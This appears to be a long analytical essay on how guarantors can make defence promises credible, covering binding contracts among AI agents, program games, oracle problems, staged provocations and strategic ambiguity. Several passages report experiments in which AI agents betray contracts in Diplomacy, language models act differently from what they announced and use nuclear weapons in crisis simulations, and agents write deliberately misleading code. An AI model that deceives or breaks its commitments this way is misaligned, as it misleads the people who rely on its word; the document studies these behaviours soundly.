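In the scenario, Britain is one of Estonia's guarantors, and an adversary makes the automated threat. To the extent that the threat worked, it made some people in Britain more willing to abandon Estonia. Automation could help an adversary frighten a guarantor out of keeping its promise, even if it could also make that promise firmer. The experiments didn't test an automated promise to defend anyone, or a threat that used only conventional weapons.

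### Contracts among learning agents

Researchers have tested binding promises more directly by letting AI agents sign contracts in games. In an early example, *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020), Hughes, Leibo and colleagues first generated 1,000 simple three-player games at random. In 54 percent of them, two players would benefit from an alliance but were tempted to betray each other.

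They then trained agents on a game called Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips and on each turn must either give one of its chips to another player or throw one away. The player with the most chips at the end wins, and tied players split the prize. Two players who swapped chips would tie for first and get half the prize each, but either would do better by accepting chips and giving none back. Agents that learned by trial and error ended up throwing away all their chips, so each got a third of the prize.

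Binding contracts removed the fear of desertion for the agents who could sign them. On each turn, an agent could propose a contract by naming a partner, an action for the partner and an action of its own. If two agents made matching offers, the game forced both to comply. When two of the three agents could sign contracts, they consistently shared the prize and left the third with nothing.

Contracts that relied on punishment worked less well. An agent that signed one lost a point if it didn't keep its promise within six time steps. In early training the agents behaved almost randomly and broke their promises by accident, so they were liable to learn that signing nothing was safest. Hughes and colleagues addressed this by pushing agents into contracts at random during training. The agents eventually formed alliances, but they gave fewer chips than under binding contracts, probably because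 partners still broke their promises occasionally.

A larger experiment used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe and usually need allies to make progress. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) let some agents agree on binding contracts about the next turn. Those agents won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't communicate. When the researchers made the contracts breakable, agents that broke them whenever doing so seemed to benefit them won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their word.

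Kramár and colleagues then had the honest agents retaliate. After a betrayal, these agents spent the rest of the game trying to reduce the traitor's chances as well as improve their own. When retaliating agents were in the majority, they won more often than habitual traitors. The researchers also tuned a traitor to choose the best moment to betray in games against six retaliating agents. It kept 99.8 percent of its contracts under one set of negotiating rules and 99.7 percent under another, and won only 1 to 2 percent more often than the retaliating agents.

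This is encouraging for everyday cooperation, but less so for a protégé at war. The tuned traitor broke its word when it had a lot to gain and the others were too weak to punish it, typically around turn 82 of about 101. It won more than half of the games in which it did so. A record of keeping 99.8 percent of promises therefore doesn't mean that q is 0.998 in a war. The protégé will need help when it is losing, and a losing ally is badly placed to punish desertion. A binding contract removes the time inconsistency that retaliation leaves in place in this case.

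### What language models do with promises

Agents that might negotiate for governments are more likely to be language models than programs specialized in one board game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Newer models have since overtaken all three. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced.

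The models chose their moves from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000 but didn't show the models the scores. An action counted as matching the announcement if their scores were within 50 points of each other.

| Model | Acted as announced | Did more than announced | Did less than announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
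| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

A guarantor that does less than it announced comes close to abandoning its ally, while one that does more may turn a border clash into a much larger war. Claude and GPT-5.2 are about equally reliable at doing what they announce, but when they fail, one tends to do less than it announced and the other more.

The models also behaved differently as the stakes rose, which the averages don't show. Claude's low-escalation actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time. In the middle range, which included nuclear threats and the first limited nuclear strikes, this fell to 27 percent, and Claude went further than it had announced in 70 percent of cases. Its opponents could see its recent record but did not adapt to the pattern.

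GPT-5.2 behaved differently when a game had a deadline. Without one, it was cautious and lost all four games it played against the other models. Its opponents had good reason to believe what it said, and they expected it to hold back, so they escalated. When the game had a deadline and GPT-5.2 faced certain defeat, it used nuclear weapons, and it won six of eight such games. In two of them, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint shortly before GPT-5.2 defeated it with a nuclear attack. An ally that had studied GPT-5.2 only in crises without a deadline would have misjudged it just as badly.

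Explicit conditional threats had little effect. Payne counted 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that," and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only 77 of them, or 27 percent. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often failed to back them up, while Claude made 34 and followed through more consistently. Opponents' descriptions of the two models reflected this difference, but they de-escalated at almost the same rate, after 27 percent of GPT-5.2's threats and 29 percent of Claude's.

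Payne also suggests that credible threats can speed up a war. Two copies of Claude rated each other as highly credible, escalated to the nuclear level by the fourth turn, and ended their game by the seventh. But two copies of GPT-5.2 rated each other just as credible and played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. Since each pair played only one game, the safest reading is that credibility matters less than what a player is credibly committed to doing.

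In some of the games, the models read in their instructions that allies were watching and would reconsider their loyalty if the leader backed down. These allies existed only in that text, and Payne leaves games with real alliances to future work. The models also had no way to bind themselves, so the simulations show how far an ally could rely on a language model's unsupported word. That is a reason to want binding promises, but the simulations did not test them.

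Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, came closer to testing it by having language models act through programs that other players could read. They first checked whether models can understand such programs. They asked models to predict, from the code alone, whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers removed comments and class names that revealed the strategy, and 84 percent when they scrambled every name in the code. Strategies that used random numbers were harder to predict.

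These are good scores, and current models would probably do better. But an error rate of one in eight would be alarming in an alliance, and the question was easy. A protégé needs to work out what the guarantor's program will do when someone attacks, which is harder than working out whether it will cooperate with a friendly partner.

The researchers then had agents built on another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages, and before each new stage an agent could read its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. Some agents were told only to maximize their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. Only the third group regularly wrote code designed to mislead, but it did not do much better than its opponents. Agents that avoided deception did only moderately worse than the others.

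Readable code seems to give some protection against a partner that intends to cheat, but the protection depended on the game. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which successful types multiply, either honest or deceptive agents could take over in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, agents that only maximized their own score always took over.

The programs also examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less later, as agents came to rely on opponents' past behavior. This is sensible in a game that repeats every few minutes, but it would be dangerous in a defense pact, because the protégé may need help only once, and years of peace reveal little about what the guarantor's program does in a war.

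Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested only two-player games with fully visible code and used no formal proofs. They left open whether code written by language models could meet machine-checkable standards of safety. The Lean proofs that AI agents wrote for Duclaux and colleagues are a large step in that direction, although they concern small programs designed for analysis. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, each program was also binding for only one stage, after which the agent could replace it. An ally reading such a program would know what its guarantor was bound to do in the current stage, but would have no assurance about the next.

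## Making help depend on the ally's conduct

In the harder version of the opening example, with a prize of 70, no single q works, because q must be at least 0.4 to deter the adversary and at most 0.3 to restrain the ally. But the first requirement applies only to unprovoked attacks and the second only to wars the ally provokes, so a guarantor that could bind itself to treat the two differently could meet both.

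### Two probabilities instead of one

Suppose the guarantor adopts a program that always sends help after an unprovoked attack and never after a provoked one. The adversary expects to lose 60 by attacking and the protégé expects to lose 30 by provoking, so neither acts. The guarantor gives up 1 for the binding device and never has to fight. The result would be the same even if the prize were 700, because a protégé that never gets help in a war it provoked can't win the prize.

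The best argument that machine-verifiable promises could end the tradeoff is that a program would apply a condition on the ally's conduct as written. Under a treaty such as the Triple Alliance, each guarantor judged for itself whether the condition held.

Any real trigger will make mistakes. Let e1 be the share of unprovoked attacks that the trigger classifies as provoked, and e2 the share of provoked wars that it classifies as unprovoked. Help then follows an unprovoked attack with probability 1 − e1 and a provoked war with probability e2. The promise works if

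1 − e1 ≥ 0.4 and e2 ≤ 0.3.

| Trigger | e1 | e2 | Adversary's gain from attacking | Protégé's gain from provoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | −60 | −30 |
| Good | 0.2 | 0.1 | −40 | −20 |
| Poor | 0.55 | 0.25 | −5 | −5 |
| Too trusting of the protégé | 0.05 | 0.4 | −55 | 10 |
| Too suspicious of the protégé | 0.7 | 0.05 | 10 | −25 |
| No information | 0.65 | 0.35 | 5 | 5 |

These conditions are surprisingly lenient. The poor trigger gets more than half of unprovoked attacks wrong, and both parties still hold back.

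The last row shows a trigger for which 1 − e1 equals e2. It sends help 35 percent of the time whoever started the war, so the guarantor is back to a single q and faces the full dilemma again, however elaborate the device. The guarantor escapes the dilemma only if 1 − e1 exceeds e2 by at least 0.1, the distance between the two limits.

A larger prize requires more accuracy. If the protégé still loses 30 when it fights alone, a prize of 270 lowers the limit on e2 from 0.3 to 0.1.

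Doubts about the device also reduce the room for error in the trigger. In the verification example, an ally that was 95 percent sure of each of the four conditions put the chance that the promise would run as written at about 0.81. Help then follows an unprovoked attack with probability 0.81(1 − e1), so e1 can be at most about 0.51 instead of 0.6. If the ally is only 80 percent sure of each condition, e1 can be at most about 0.02, which would require a nearly perfect trigger.

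Historical evidence modestly supports the idea that conditions restrain allies. *Ally provocateur* (Benson, Bentley and Ray 2013) examines which states started militarized disputes, by using, displaying or threatening force, between 1816 and 2000. It focuses on revisionist states, which had publicly said that they wanted to change the status quo with a particular rival, and treats each year for each pair of states as a separate case. Revisionist states with an unconditional promise of help against the rival started a dispute in 109 of 159 cases, or 69 percent, compared with 49 percent for revisionist states without such a promise.

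The comparison with conditional promises is closer. The coefficients in the full model imply that a revisionist state's odds of starting a dispute are about 1.6 times as high with an unconditional promise as with a conditional one. But when Benson and colleagues convert their results into changes in probability, being revisionist adds 31.8 percentage points on its own, 31.9 when combined with a conditional promise, and 32.2 when combined with an unconditional one. The data also record whichever side began the dispute as the initiator, so a protégé that goaded its rival into making the first threat would appear as the victim.

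### Facts that code can't check

A program that carries out the conditional promise must contain something like "if the attack was unprovoked, send help." An ally's software may be able to prove that the program will send help whenever its input is "unprovoked," but it can't prove that the input is true.

Blockchain developers call this the oracle problem. An oracle is a service that supplies a smart contract with facts from outside the blockchain. The contract can't fetch them directly, because every computer on the network has to repeat the calculation and get the same answer. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explains that a query to an outside source could return different results at different times. Someone therefore has to deliver the fact as data. *An Extended Pattern Collection for Blockchain-based Applications* (2025)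 points out that the computers can check the sender's digital signature but not whether the data are correct.

Even with flawless code, a defense promise would need an outside source to judge who started a war. *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (2025) gives the example of a contract that swaps two currencies. The traders don't need to trust each other, but the contract still relies on an outside source for the exchange rate.

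*Farewell to Westphalia* (2025), a book on blockchain governance, compares oracles to sense organs and notes that people also have to rely on their senses. Human guarantors have always depended on reports that might be false. But a government that suspects its informants can withhold help while it investigates, and a binding device is designed to remove that option.

Criminals already exploit this weakness for money. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, decentralized finance services lost more than $400 million to 41 oracle manipulation attacks in 2022, or about $10 million per attack. An adversary that hoped to take a province without fighting the guarantor would have much more to gain, and it would have an intelligence service to carry out the manipulation.

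Even undisputed facts may not settle whether a condition has been met. In January 2026, American special forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in a raid on Caracas that killed 75 people. Traders on Polymarket, a website for betting on events, had wagered more than $10.5 million on whether the United States would invade Venezuela that year. Quartz reported that Polymarket ruled the raid was not an invasion, because the contract required a "military offensive intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela." The ruling depended on what the United States intended, and cameras could not have recorded that.

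Provocation is at least as hard to define. If it means firing the first shot, sensors might detect it, but a protégé could arm rebels or blockade a port until its adversary fired first. If it means trying to bring about a war, the definition captures what the guarantor cares about but depends on the protégé's motives. A protégé that strikes first because an invasion force is gathering at its border might count as a provoker under the first definition and a victim under the second. The allies have to choose a definition before the crisis, and an adversary that can read it may learn how much it can do without activating the promise.

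### Attacks of doubtful authorship

Sometimes nobody can say with confidence who attacked, or whether an attack happened. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) modeled this problem in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, with cyberattacks in mind. They distinguish three errors. In a false alarm, the defender perceives an attack that didn't happen. In a detection failure, it misses a real one. In misidentification, it blames the wrong party.

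All three have happened. In 1998 the Pentagon found intruders in its networks while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq. Investigators at first blamed Iraq, and a strike team went to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Iran long blamed faulty parts and incompetence for the damage that Stuxnet, a computer worm, did to its nuclear centrifuges. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database. The attempt was a test by hackers working for the party's Michigan branch.

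In the model, several potential attackers may get a chance to strike one defender. The defender sees an imperfect signal and decides whether to retaliate against anyone. It gains by hitting the guilty party and loses by hitting an innocent one. The defender is protecting itself, but a guarantor's trigger would be subject to the same errors.

In this model, deterrence depends on how much attacking raises the adversary's risk of retaliation. False alarms weaken deterrence because they expose a peaceful adversary to retaliation too. In the running example, suppose the trigger reports an attack 10 percent of the time when the adversary has done nothing, and the guarantor then fights. A peaceful adversary now expects to lose 6, so deterrence requires a q of at least 0.46 instead of 0.4. The guarantor also fights wars that neither side started.

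If one attacker strikes more often, the defender suspects it more after every incident and suspects the others less, which lowers their risk and makes them bolder. A guarantor that designs a trigger around its protégé's main enemy may therefore make it safer for minor enemies to attack.

Attackers can exploit such suspicions. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence routed its attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. Baliga and colleagues show that, other things equal, an attacker is more attractive to imitate if it is more aggressive or if its attacks are easier to detect and identify. A protégé faking an attack on itself would have the same reason to imitate a notorious enemy.

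Better evidence can even make deterrence worse. In one of their examples, the United States sees suspicious traffic from North Korean servers, which could be either an attack or a false alarm. North Korea attacks at one in four opportunities. American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, which they can find in a quarter of its attacks. When the code is missing, suspicious traffic is now weaker evidence of an attack than before, so the United States retaliates only a third of the time instead of two-thirds. As a result, North Korea attacks at one in three opportunities.

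This setback depends on the defender deciding afresh after each incident. A defender that had bound itself beforehand could keep to its old rule and lose nothing from the discovery. Baliga and colleagues substantially strengthen the case for binding promises by proving that every attacker attacks less often, or no more often, when the defender can commit in advance.

The best binding rule can call for more retaliation on strong evidence and less on weak evidence. In another example, the defender may receive a strong signal of an attack or a middling one that is equally likely with or without an attack. A defender that can't commit retaliates half the time after either signal. One that can commit retaliates three-quarters of the time after the strong signal and never after the middling one, since retaliating after a signal that is equally likely either way deters nobody. A guarantor could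 write a similarly high standard of proof into its trigger, but an adversary able to read the trigger would look for attacks that leave only middling evidence.

### Staged and concealed provocations

An error rate measured on ordinary incidents is a poor guide to how often the trigger will err in a crisis that someone has designed to fool it. The adversary gains by making an unprovoked attack look provoked, which raises e1, while the protégé gains by making a provoked war look unprovoked, which raises e2.

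On 31 August 1939, SS men posing as Poles seized a German radio station at Gleiwitz to help create a pretext for invading Poland. Britain and France didn't believe the story and declared war on Germany three days later. But a trigger that accepted a hostile broadcast as proof of provocation would have left Poland without help.

Suppose a trigger normally has an e1 of 0.1. An adversary that simply attacks meets the guarantor 90 percent of the time and expects to lose 50. It could instead send commandos in the protégé's uniforms to shell one of its own border posts, and then invade in supposed self-defense. If this deception works two times in three, and the trigger makes its usual errors otherwise, then

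e1 = 2/3 + (1/3 × 0.1) = 0.7.

Help now comes only 30 percent of the time, and the adversary expects to gain 10. If staging the incident reduces that gain by 4, the adversary still gains 6. Without that reduction, the deception is worthwhile if it works more than about 56 percent of the time.

A protégé can do the reverse. Suppose e2 is also normally 0.1, so that an open provocation has an expected loss of 20. The protégé could secretly sabotage the adversary's pipelines, delete the records and wait for the adversary to hit back. The sensors would then show an attack with no visible cause. If the concealment works half the time,

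e2 = 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.55,

and the protégé expects to gain 25. The guarantor ends up in a war that the protégé started, and its own device prevents it from staying out.

Concealment benefits the protégé here if it works more than about 22 percent of the time, so the protégé can abuse this trigger more easily than the adversary can. Real protégés may also have other advantages, since much of the evidence of what they did is on their own territory.

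If both tricks are available, help comes after 30 percent of staged unprovoked attacks and 55 percent of concealed provocations. The trigger is then worse than uninformative, because it helps a guilty protégé more often than an innocent one. Changing the burden of proof only changes which side can exploit the trigger. A promise to help unless someone proves provocation makes concealment easier for the protégé, while a promise to help only if the protégé proves its innocence makes it easier for an adversary to get away with an attack by creating confusion.

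### Better evidence and what it costs

One remedy is to collect evidence from many sensors that no single party controls. *Swarm Oracle* (2025) proposes networks of autonomous robots that observe their surroundings directly and supply data to a blockchain. Allies might place similar devices along a border and use the majority reading to decide whether the commitment is triggered. If each of three sensors is wrong 20 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 10 percent of the time.

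Sensors near a staged raid won't make independent errors, though, because they would all accurately record soldiers in the protégé's uniforms firing on the adversary's post. Shared sensors therefore protect better against false reports than against staged events, and they also show everyone with access where the protégé keeps its forces. Work by Baliga and colleagues suggests that the allies should spend their money on identifying attackers, because detecting more attacks without knowing who launched them can weaken deterrence.

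People could review the evidence before the trigger takes effect. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* favors combining AI judgment with human oversight, partly because no oracle can maximize scalability, decentralization and truthfulness at once. Human reviewers might have recognized that the Gleiwitz attack was staged. But if they work for the guarantor, they may find reasons to stay out of a war it doesn't want, which brings back the fear of abandonment. Outsiders would have less motive to do so, but both sides would try to influence them, and the protégé might lose territory while they deliberated.

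If software controls the protégé's forces, the guarantor could inspect that software instead of trying to reconstruct what happened at the border. Suppose the protégé proves that its program controls every weapon it has and never fires unless fired upon. The guarantor can then promise help with much less fear of entrapment, and the adversary will find it harder to blame the protégé for a staged raid. Part of the problem becomes checking code rather than establishing facts, and the methods of program games are better suited to that.

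This would require the protégé to give up preemptive strikes, and its code might reveal how it plans to fight. The proof also covers only the forces that the program controls. A minister can still start a war by telephoning a militia leader or hiring hackers.

The protégé might also have evidence of its innocence that it is afraid to share. For instance, radar records could show that none of its guns fired but reveal where its air defenses are. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study this kind of problem with an example where two countries dispute a territory. The first offers a split, and they fight if the second refuses. Only the second country knows whether its own army is strong. If the first thinks that army is probably weak, it offers too little, and the second goes to war if it is strong.

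The second country could let inspectors in to prove its strength. Economists have found that in many situations, those who can prove something will disclose it, because everyone takes silence as a bad sign. But here the inspectors would also discover the country's weak point, which the first country could then attack. So the second country refuses inspections that could have prevented a war, and the war happens.

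DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this with programs that reveal a country's secrets only if the other country's program is bound to reveal its own and to carry out the agreed settlement. A country that submits any other program learns nothing and faces punishment. They prove a folk theorem for these games. Any achievable outcome can be an equilibrium if each player, given what it knows at the start, expects to do at least as well as it could under punishment. This includes every outcome that can't be improved for one player without hurting another.

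They also describe a program that does this without requiring the others to be exact copies. Like Oesterheld's program for mutual defense, it has a small probability ε of cooperating without checking. A cheat can exploit this, but with ε at 1 percent, it can gain at most about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game.

In an alliance, the protégé would send its radar records to a program that could use them only to judge the trigger. An innocent protégé could then clear itself safely, which would lower e1. The guarantor could also become more suspicious of a protégé that withheld its records, which would lower e2.

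Reading a program's code could reveal the secrets it is meant to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that the agents put copies of themselves in a sealed computing environment, where the copies inspect each other and report only permitted results. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the environment deletes its contents. They acknowledge that current institutions and AI systems are not transparent enough for this scheme, and that separately trained neural networks may not understand each other's commitments.

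The theorem is also limited for defense promises because it assumes that whatever a player discloses is true. The model doesn't cover a protégé that can forge its radar records or that never recorded its sabotage. Conditional disclosure makes honest parties willing to share what they know, but it doesn't solve the oracle problem for parties that aren't honest.

### When conduct is too hard to observe

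Benson reaches a similar conclusion about human alliances. In the basic model of *A Theory of Commitment Design* (2012), a chapter of his book, the guarantor can observe all the actions that lead to war. He then allows either the adversary or the protégé to start the confrontation, so that he can study promises that depend on who did what. In *Testing the Implications for Alliance Design* (2012), Benson reports that conditional promises and probabilistic ones, under which the guarantor might or might not intervene, can both balance deterrence against moral hazard. But when the parties' actions are unobservable, the theory tends to favor probabilistic or unconditional promises over conditional ones.

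The error conditions suggest why. The less the guarantor can observe, the closer 1 − e1 comes to e2, and the less a condition achieves. A guarantor that cares deeply about its ally may then prefer to drop the condition and accept some moral hazard rather than risk leaving an innocent ally undefended.

American policy toward Taiwan in 1954 fits this pattern. In its treaty with Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists, the United States firmly committed itself to defending Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores. It left the defense of Quemoy and other small Nationalist-held islands just off the Chinese coast to future "mutual agreement." The Nationalists and Communists skirmished constantly around these islands. Benson notes that many of the clashes would have been hard to monitor, so Washington would have struggled to tell who was to blame, and Chiang might have used a firm promise to draw the United States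 into a war with China.

A guarantor that can't tell who started a war can rely on vagueness instead only if a single value of q both deters the adversary and restrains the protégé. With a prize of 70, no value of q does both, so the guarantor must either leave its protégé exposed to attack or give it a reason to start a war.

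## What ambiguity achieves that a precise promise may not

The guarantor faces that choice only if the adversary and the protégé assign the same single value to q. If the guarantor can prevent this by being vague, a precise promise would give up a useful advantage.

The word "ambiguity" covers several situations. Everyone may know the odds that the guarantor will fight, as with a coin toss. Nobody may be able to assign a probability to it, which economists call Knightian uncertainty after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from ordinary risk in 1921. Or the guarantor may know what it will do and keep it secret. In late 2025, President Trump would not tell CBS what he would do if China attacked Taiwan, saying "I can't give away my secrets," as Small Wars Journal reports.

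### Precise odds without certain help

The economist Thomas Schelling described a threat with known odds in his 1959 essay *The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance*. He imagined a box containing a roulette wheel and a device certain to provoke total war. The owner tells the Russians the exact odds that a spin will set off the device, and shows them that the wheel will spin once a day until they meet his demands and that he can't stop it. He never has to decide to start a war, so the Russians don't have to wonder whether he would.

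Schelling's box was meant to force an adversary to do something, so it kept spinning until the adversary gave in. A guarantor would want a box that spins once, and only after an attack. In the opening example with a prize of 20, suppose the box sends help with a probability of one half. The adversary then expects to lose 10 by attacking, and the protégé expects to lose 5 by provoking it, so neither acts. The guarantor's promise is precise and binding, even though chance decides whether help comes.

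Schelling thought that a needlessly large threat does no harm in ordinary deterrence, because nothing happens unless the enemy acts. That is right when only the enemy hears the threat, but a guarantor's protégé hears it too, and the excess makes it worthwhile for the protégé to provoke a war.

Software could run this kind of verifiable lottery. Suppose the guarantor, the protégé and the adversary each choose a secret number from 0 to 99 and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, which prevents them from changing the number later but doesn't reveal it. After an attack, they reveal their numbers. The program adds them, keeps the last two digits and sends help if the result is below 50. If even one of them chose at random and kept the number secret, the others can't shift the odds.

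The rules would have to cover a party that refuses to reveal its number because it dislikes the result it expects. A refusal by the guarantor or the adversary could count as a draw for help, and a refusal by the protégé as a draw against help. The draw also has to come after the attack. If the adversary learned the result beforehand, q would be 0 or 1, and the adversary would attack whenever q was 0.

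Schelling remarked that a government can't raise the risk of war just by announcing that it was 2 percent ready to go to war yesterday and is 7 percent ready today. It has to do something that leaves everyone less sure of keeping control, such as sending troops. A verifiable lottery would make the announcement believable. Schelling also doubted the advice to "keep the enemy guessing" about the guarantor's own preferences, since the enemy can often work out that the guarantor would rather not fight.

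A stated probability also keeps the adversary and the protégé from estimating q differently. If the guarantor is vague, the adversary might put q at 0.3 and the protégé might put it at 0.7. With the prize of 20, the adversary then expects to gain 10 by attacking and the protégé expects to gain 5 by provoking, even though a shared estimate of 0.5 would have restrained both. So when the guarantor needs a middling q, a precise lottery works better than Grey's evasions could. Its main drawback is that if deterrence fails anyway, it abandons an innocent protégé half the time.

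### When nobody knows the odds

A lottery fixes only a single q, so it can't help with the prize of 70. The case for ambiguity in the strict sense starts from Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever color wins the prize. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this, because someone who thought red unlikely there should be happy to bet on black.

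Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion. In its strictest form, a person considers every probability that might be right and judges each action by the probability that makes that action look worst. Suppose the adversary and the protégé both think this way and know only that q lies between 0.2 and 0.5. The adversary fares worst if the guarantor fights, so it acts as if q were 0.5, while the protégé fares worst if the guarantor stays out, so it acts as if q were 0.2.

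| What the others know about q | Adversary's gain from attacking | Protégé's gain from provoking, prize of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.2 | 20 | −10 |
| Exactly 0.35 | 5 | 5 |
| Exactly 0.5 | −10 | 20 |
| Somewhere from 0.2 to 0.5 | −10 (worst case) | −10 (worst case) |

A range works for these payoffs if its top is at least 0.4 and its bottom is at most 0.3. Since the bottom can be as low as 0, some range works no matter how large the protégé's prize is.

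Complete uncertainty, where the probability of help could be anything from 0 to 1, would have the same effect on this adversary and protégé as a perfect trigger. The adversary would act as if help were certain after an attack, and the protégé would act as if it would never get help in a war it provoked. The guarantor wouldn't need evidence about who started the war. It could also tell both of them the same thing, so there would be no conflicting messages to leak.

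### Greenberg's peace negotiation

In 2000 the economist Joseph Greenberg described a game in which this kind of uncertainty keeps the peace. Sass's thesis, *Ellsberg Games and the Strategic Use of Ambiguity* (2013), used the game to show what players can achieve if they may base their actions on an urn of unknown composition as well as on dice or coins.

Two small countries, A and B, are negotiating while a superpower watches. If both choose peace, all three players get a payoff of 4. If either chooses war, the superpower punishes one country and supports the other, but it can't tell which was responsible. A country that breaks the peace gets 0 if the superpower punishes it and 9 if the superpower punishes the other. The superpower gets 1 for punishing the guilty country and 0 for punishing the innocent one.

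Let P be the probability that the superpower punishes A. If B is peaceful, A expects 9(1 − P) from war, so it prefers peace only if

9(1 − P) ≤ 4, or P ≥ 5/9.

If A is peaceful, B expects 9P from war, so it prefers peace only if

9P ≤ 4, or P ≤ 4/9.

No probability meets both conditions. At P = 1/2, each country expects a payoff of 4.5 from breaking the peace and 4 from keeping it. In the game's only Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own), B chooses war, A and the superpower each choose between two options with equal probability, and war is certain. The expected payoffs are 4.5 for each country and 0.5 for the superpower.

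Now suppose the countries know only that P lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Country A values war at 3.6 because P might be 0.6, and Country B values it at 3.6 because P might be 0.4, so both choose peace. Sass proves that any range that starts below 4/9 and ends above 5/9 has this effect. The superpower has no reason to change its strategy, since it gets 4 and never has to punish anyone.

Only the superpower gains from the ambiguity. Each small country gets 4 instead of the 4.5 it averaged in the war equilibrium. The two countries could avoid this loss if they trusted each other enough. When A starts the war, their payoffs always add up to 9, so an agreement to split the total equally would guarantee each of them 4.5 whatever the superpower did. An adversary and a protégé are unlikely to make such an agreement, so ambiguity is more likely to hold in an alliance than in this game.

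Greenberg had in mind the talks between Egypt and Israel that the United States mediated after the 1973 war. Henry Kissinger suggested in his memoirs that the talks succeeded partly because both sides feared American punishment if the talks collapsed. Sass treats this as a first piece of evidence for the theory, but it is thin, because the same fear could have come from ordinary risk or from each side privately expecting to get the blame. Sass notes that peace in this game is also possible under several older theories, in which players can hold different or mistaken beliefs.

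### Why a weaker guarantor may have to be clear

Stanca and Porcellacchia (2023), in *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment*, model a great power, such as the United States, deciding whether to protect a smaller state, such as Taiwan, from another great power, such as China. Neutrality invites aggression, and protection leads to moral hazard, such as lower Taiwanese defense spending. They find that ambiguity in Ellsberg's sense deters best. Under such ambiguity, China behaves as if the United States would defend Taiwan, while Taiwan behaves as if it would not.

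Stanca and Porcellacchia then show that only a great power sufficiently stronger than its rival can use this strategy. Once China is about as powerful as the United States, it can offer Taiwan guarantees of its own, and an ambiguous American position may lead Taiwan to change sides. The United States would then make a firmer commitment, giving up some deterrence to keep its partner. They think this may explain why great powers collect more allies when they are closely matched, as in the formation of NATO and the Warsaw Pact.

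The running example shows how this could happen. Suppose the protégé expects an attack sooner or later, values its survival at 10 and can survive only if somebody defends it. With q between 0.2 and 0.5, it acts on the worst case, 0.2, and so values the guarantor's protection at 2. A rival then offers protection on unpleasant terms that the protégé values at 4. To match this offer, the guarantor has to raise the bottom of q's range to 0.4. The guarantor keeps its protégé but can no longer restrain it, because the protégé now expects to gain at least 10 by provoking a war with the prize of 70.

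Another result from Sass helps explain why ambiguity can push a protégé away. Players in many games have what she calls an immunization strategy, which gives the same expected payoff whatever the opponent does. In one matching game, a player who chooses heads a third of the time gets an average payoff of 1/3 against any opponent, however ambiguous. In the running example, ambiguity preserves the peace because staying quiet is the action that doesn't depend on the guarantor. For a protégé that expects to be attacked anyway, the equivalent might be to build nuclear weapons or make a deal with the adversary.

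Stanca and Porcellacchia presented the model in 2023 as an explanation of why the United States was about to abandon strategic ambiguity toward Taiwan. Three years later, the United States had not given Taiwan a firm guarantee, and its president was refusing to say what he would do. The prediction has not come true so far, but this doesn't refute the model, since the balance of power may not have shifted far enough.

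### Parties that don't act on the worst case

The argument for ambiguity depends heavily on how the adversary and the protégé make decisions. An agent that maximizes expected utility averages over the possible values of q. If both regard every value between 0.2 and 0.5 as equally likely, each uses 0.35 and expects to gain 5 by acting. Hiding the odds then has the same effect as announcing a q of 0.35, which restrains neither of them.

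Optimists are even harder to restrain. An adversary that assumed the most favorable odds would use a probability of 0.2, an equally optimistic protégé would use 0.5, and each would expect to gain 20. Leaders who consider starting wars may well be more optimistic than most people.

Suppose each party is cautious but not completely pessimistic, and gives weight *w* to its worst case and 1 − *w* to its best case. With a range from 0.2 to 0.5, the adversary acts as if q were 0.2 + 0.3*w* and the protégé as if it were 0.5 − 0.3*w*. Both hold back only if *w* is at least two-thirds. If the guarantor widens the range to run from 0 to 0.7, a *w* of about 0.57 is enough, but no range works if *w* is one-half or less.

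This matters for AI agents because their owners can choose how the agents treat uncertainty. The guarantor's ambiguity would no longer restrain a protégé that delegated its decisions to a program that averages over unknown odds. An adversary that could read the program would know this. Ambiguity may therefore work best on human leaders, who are often averse to it, and poorly on software designed to defeat it.

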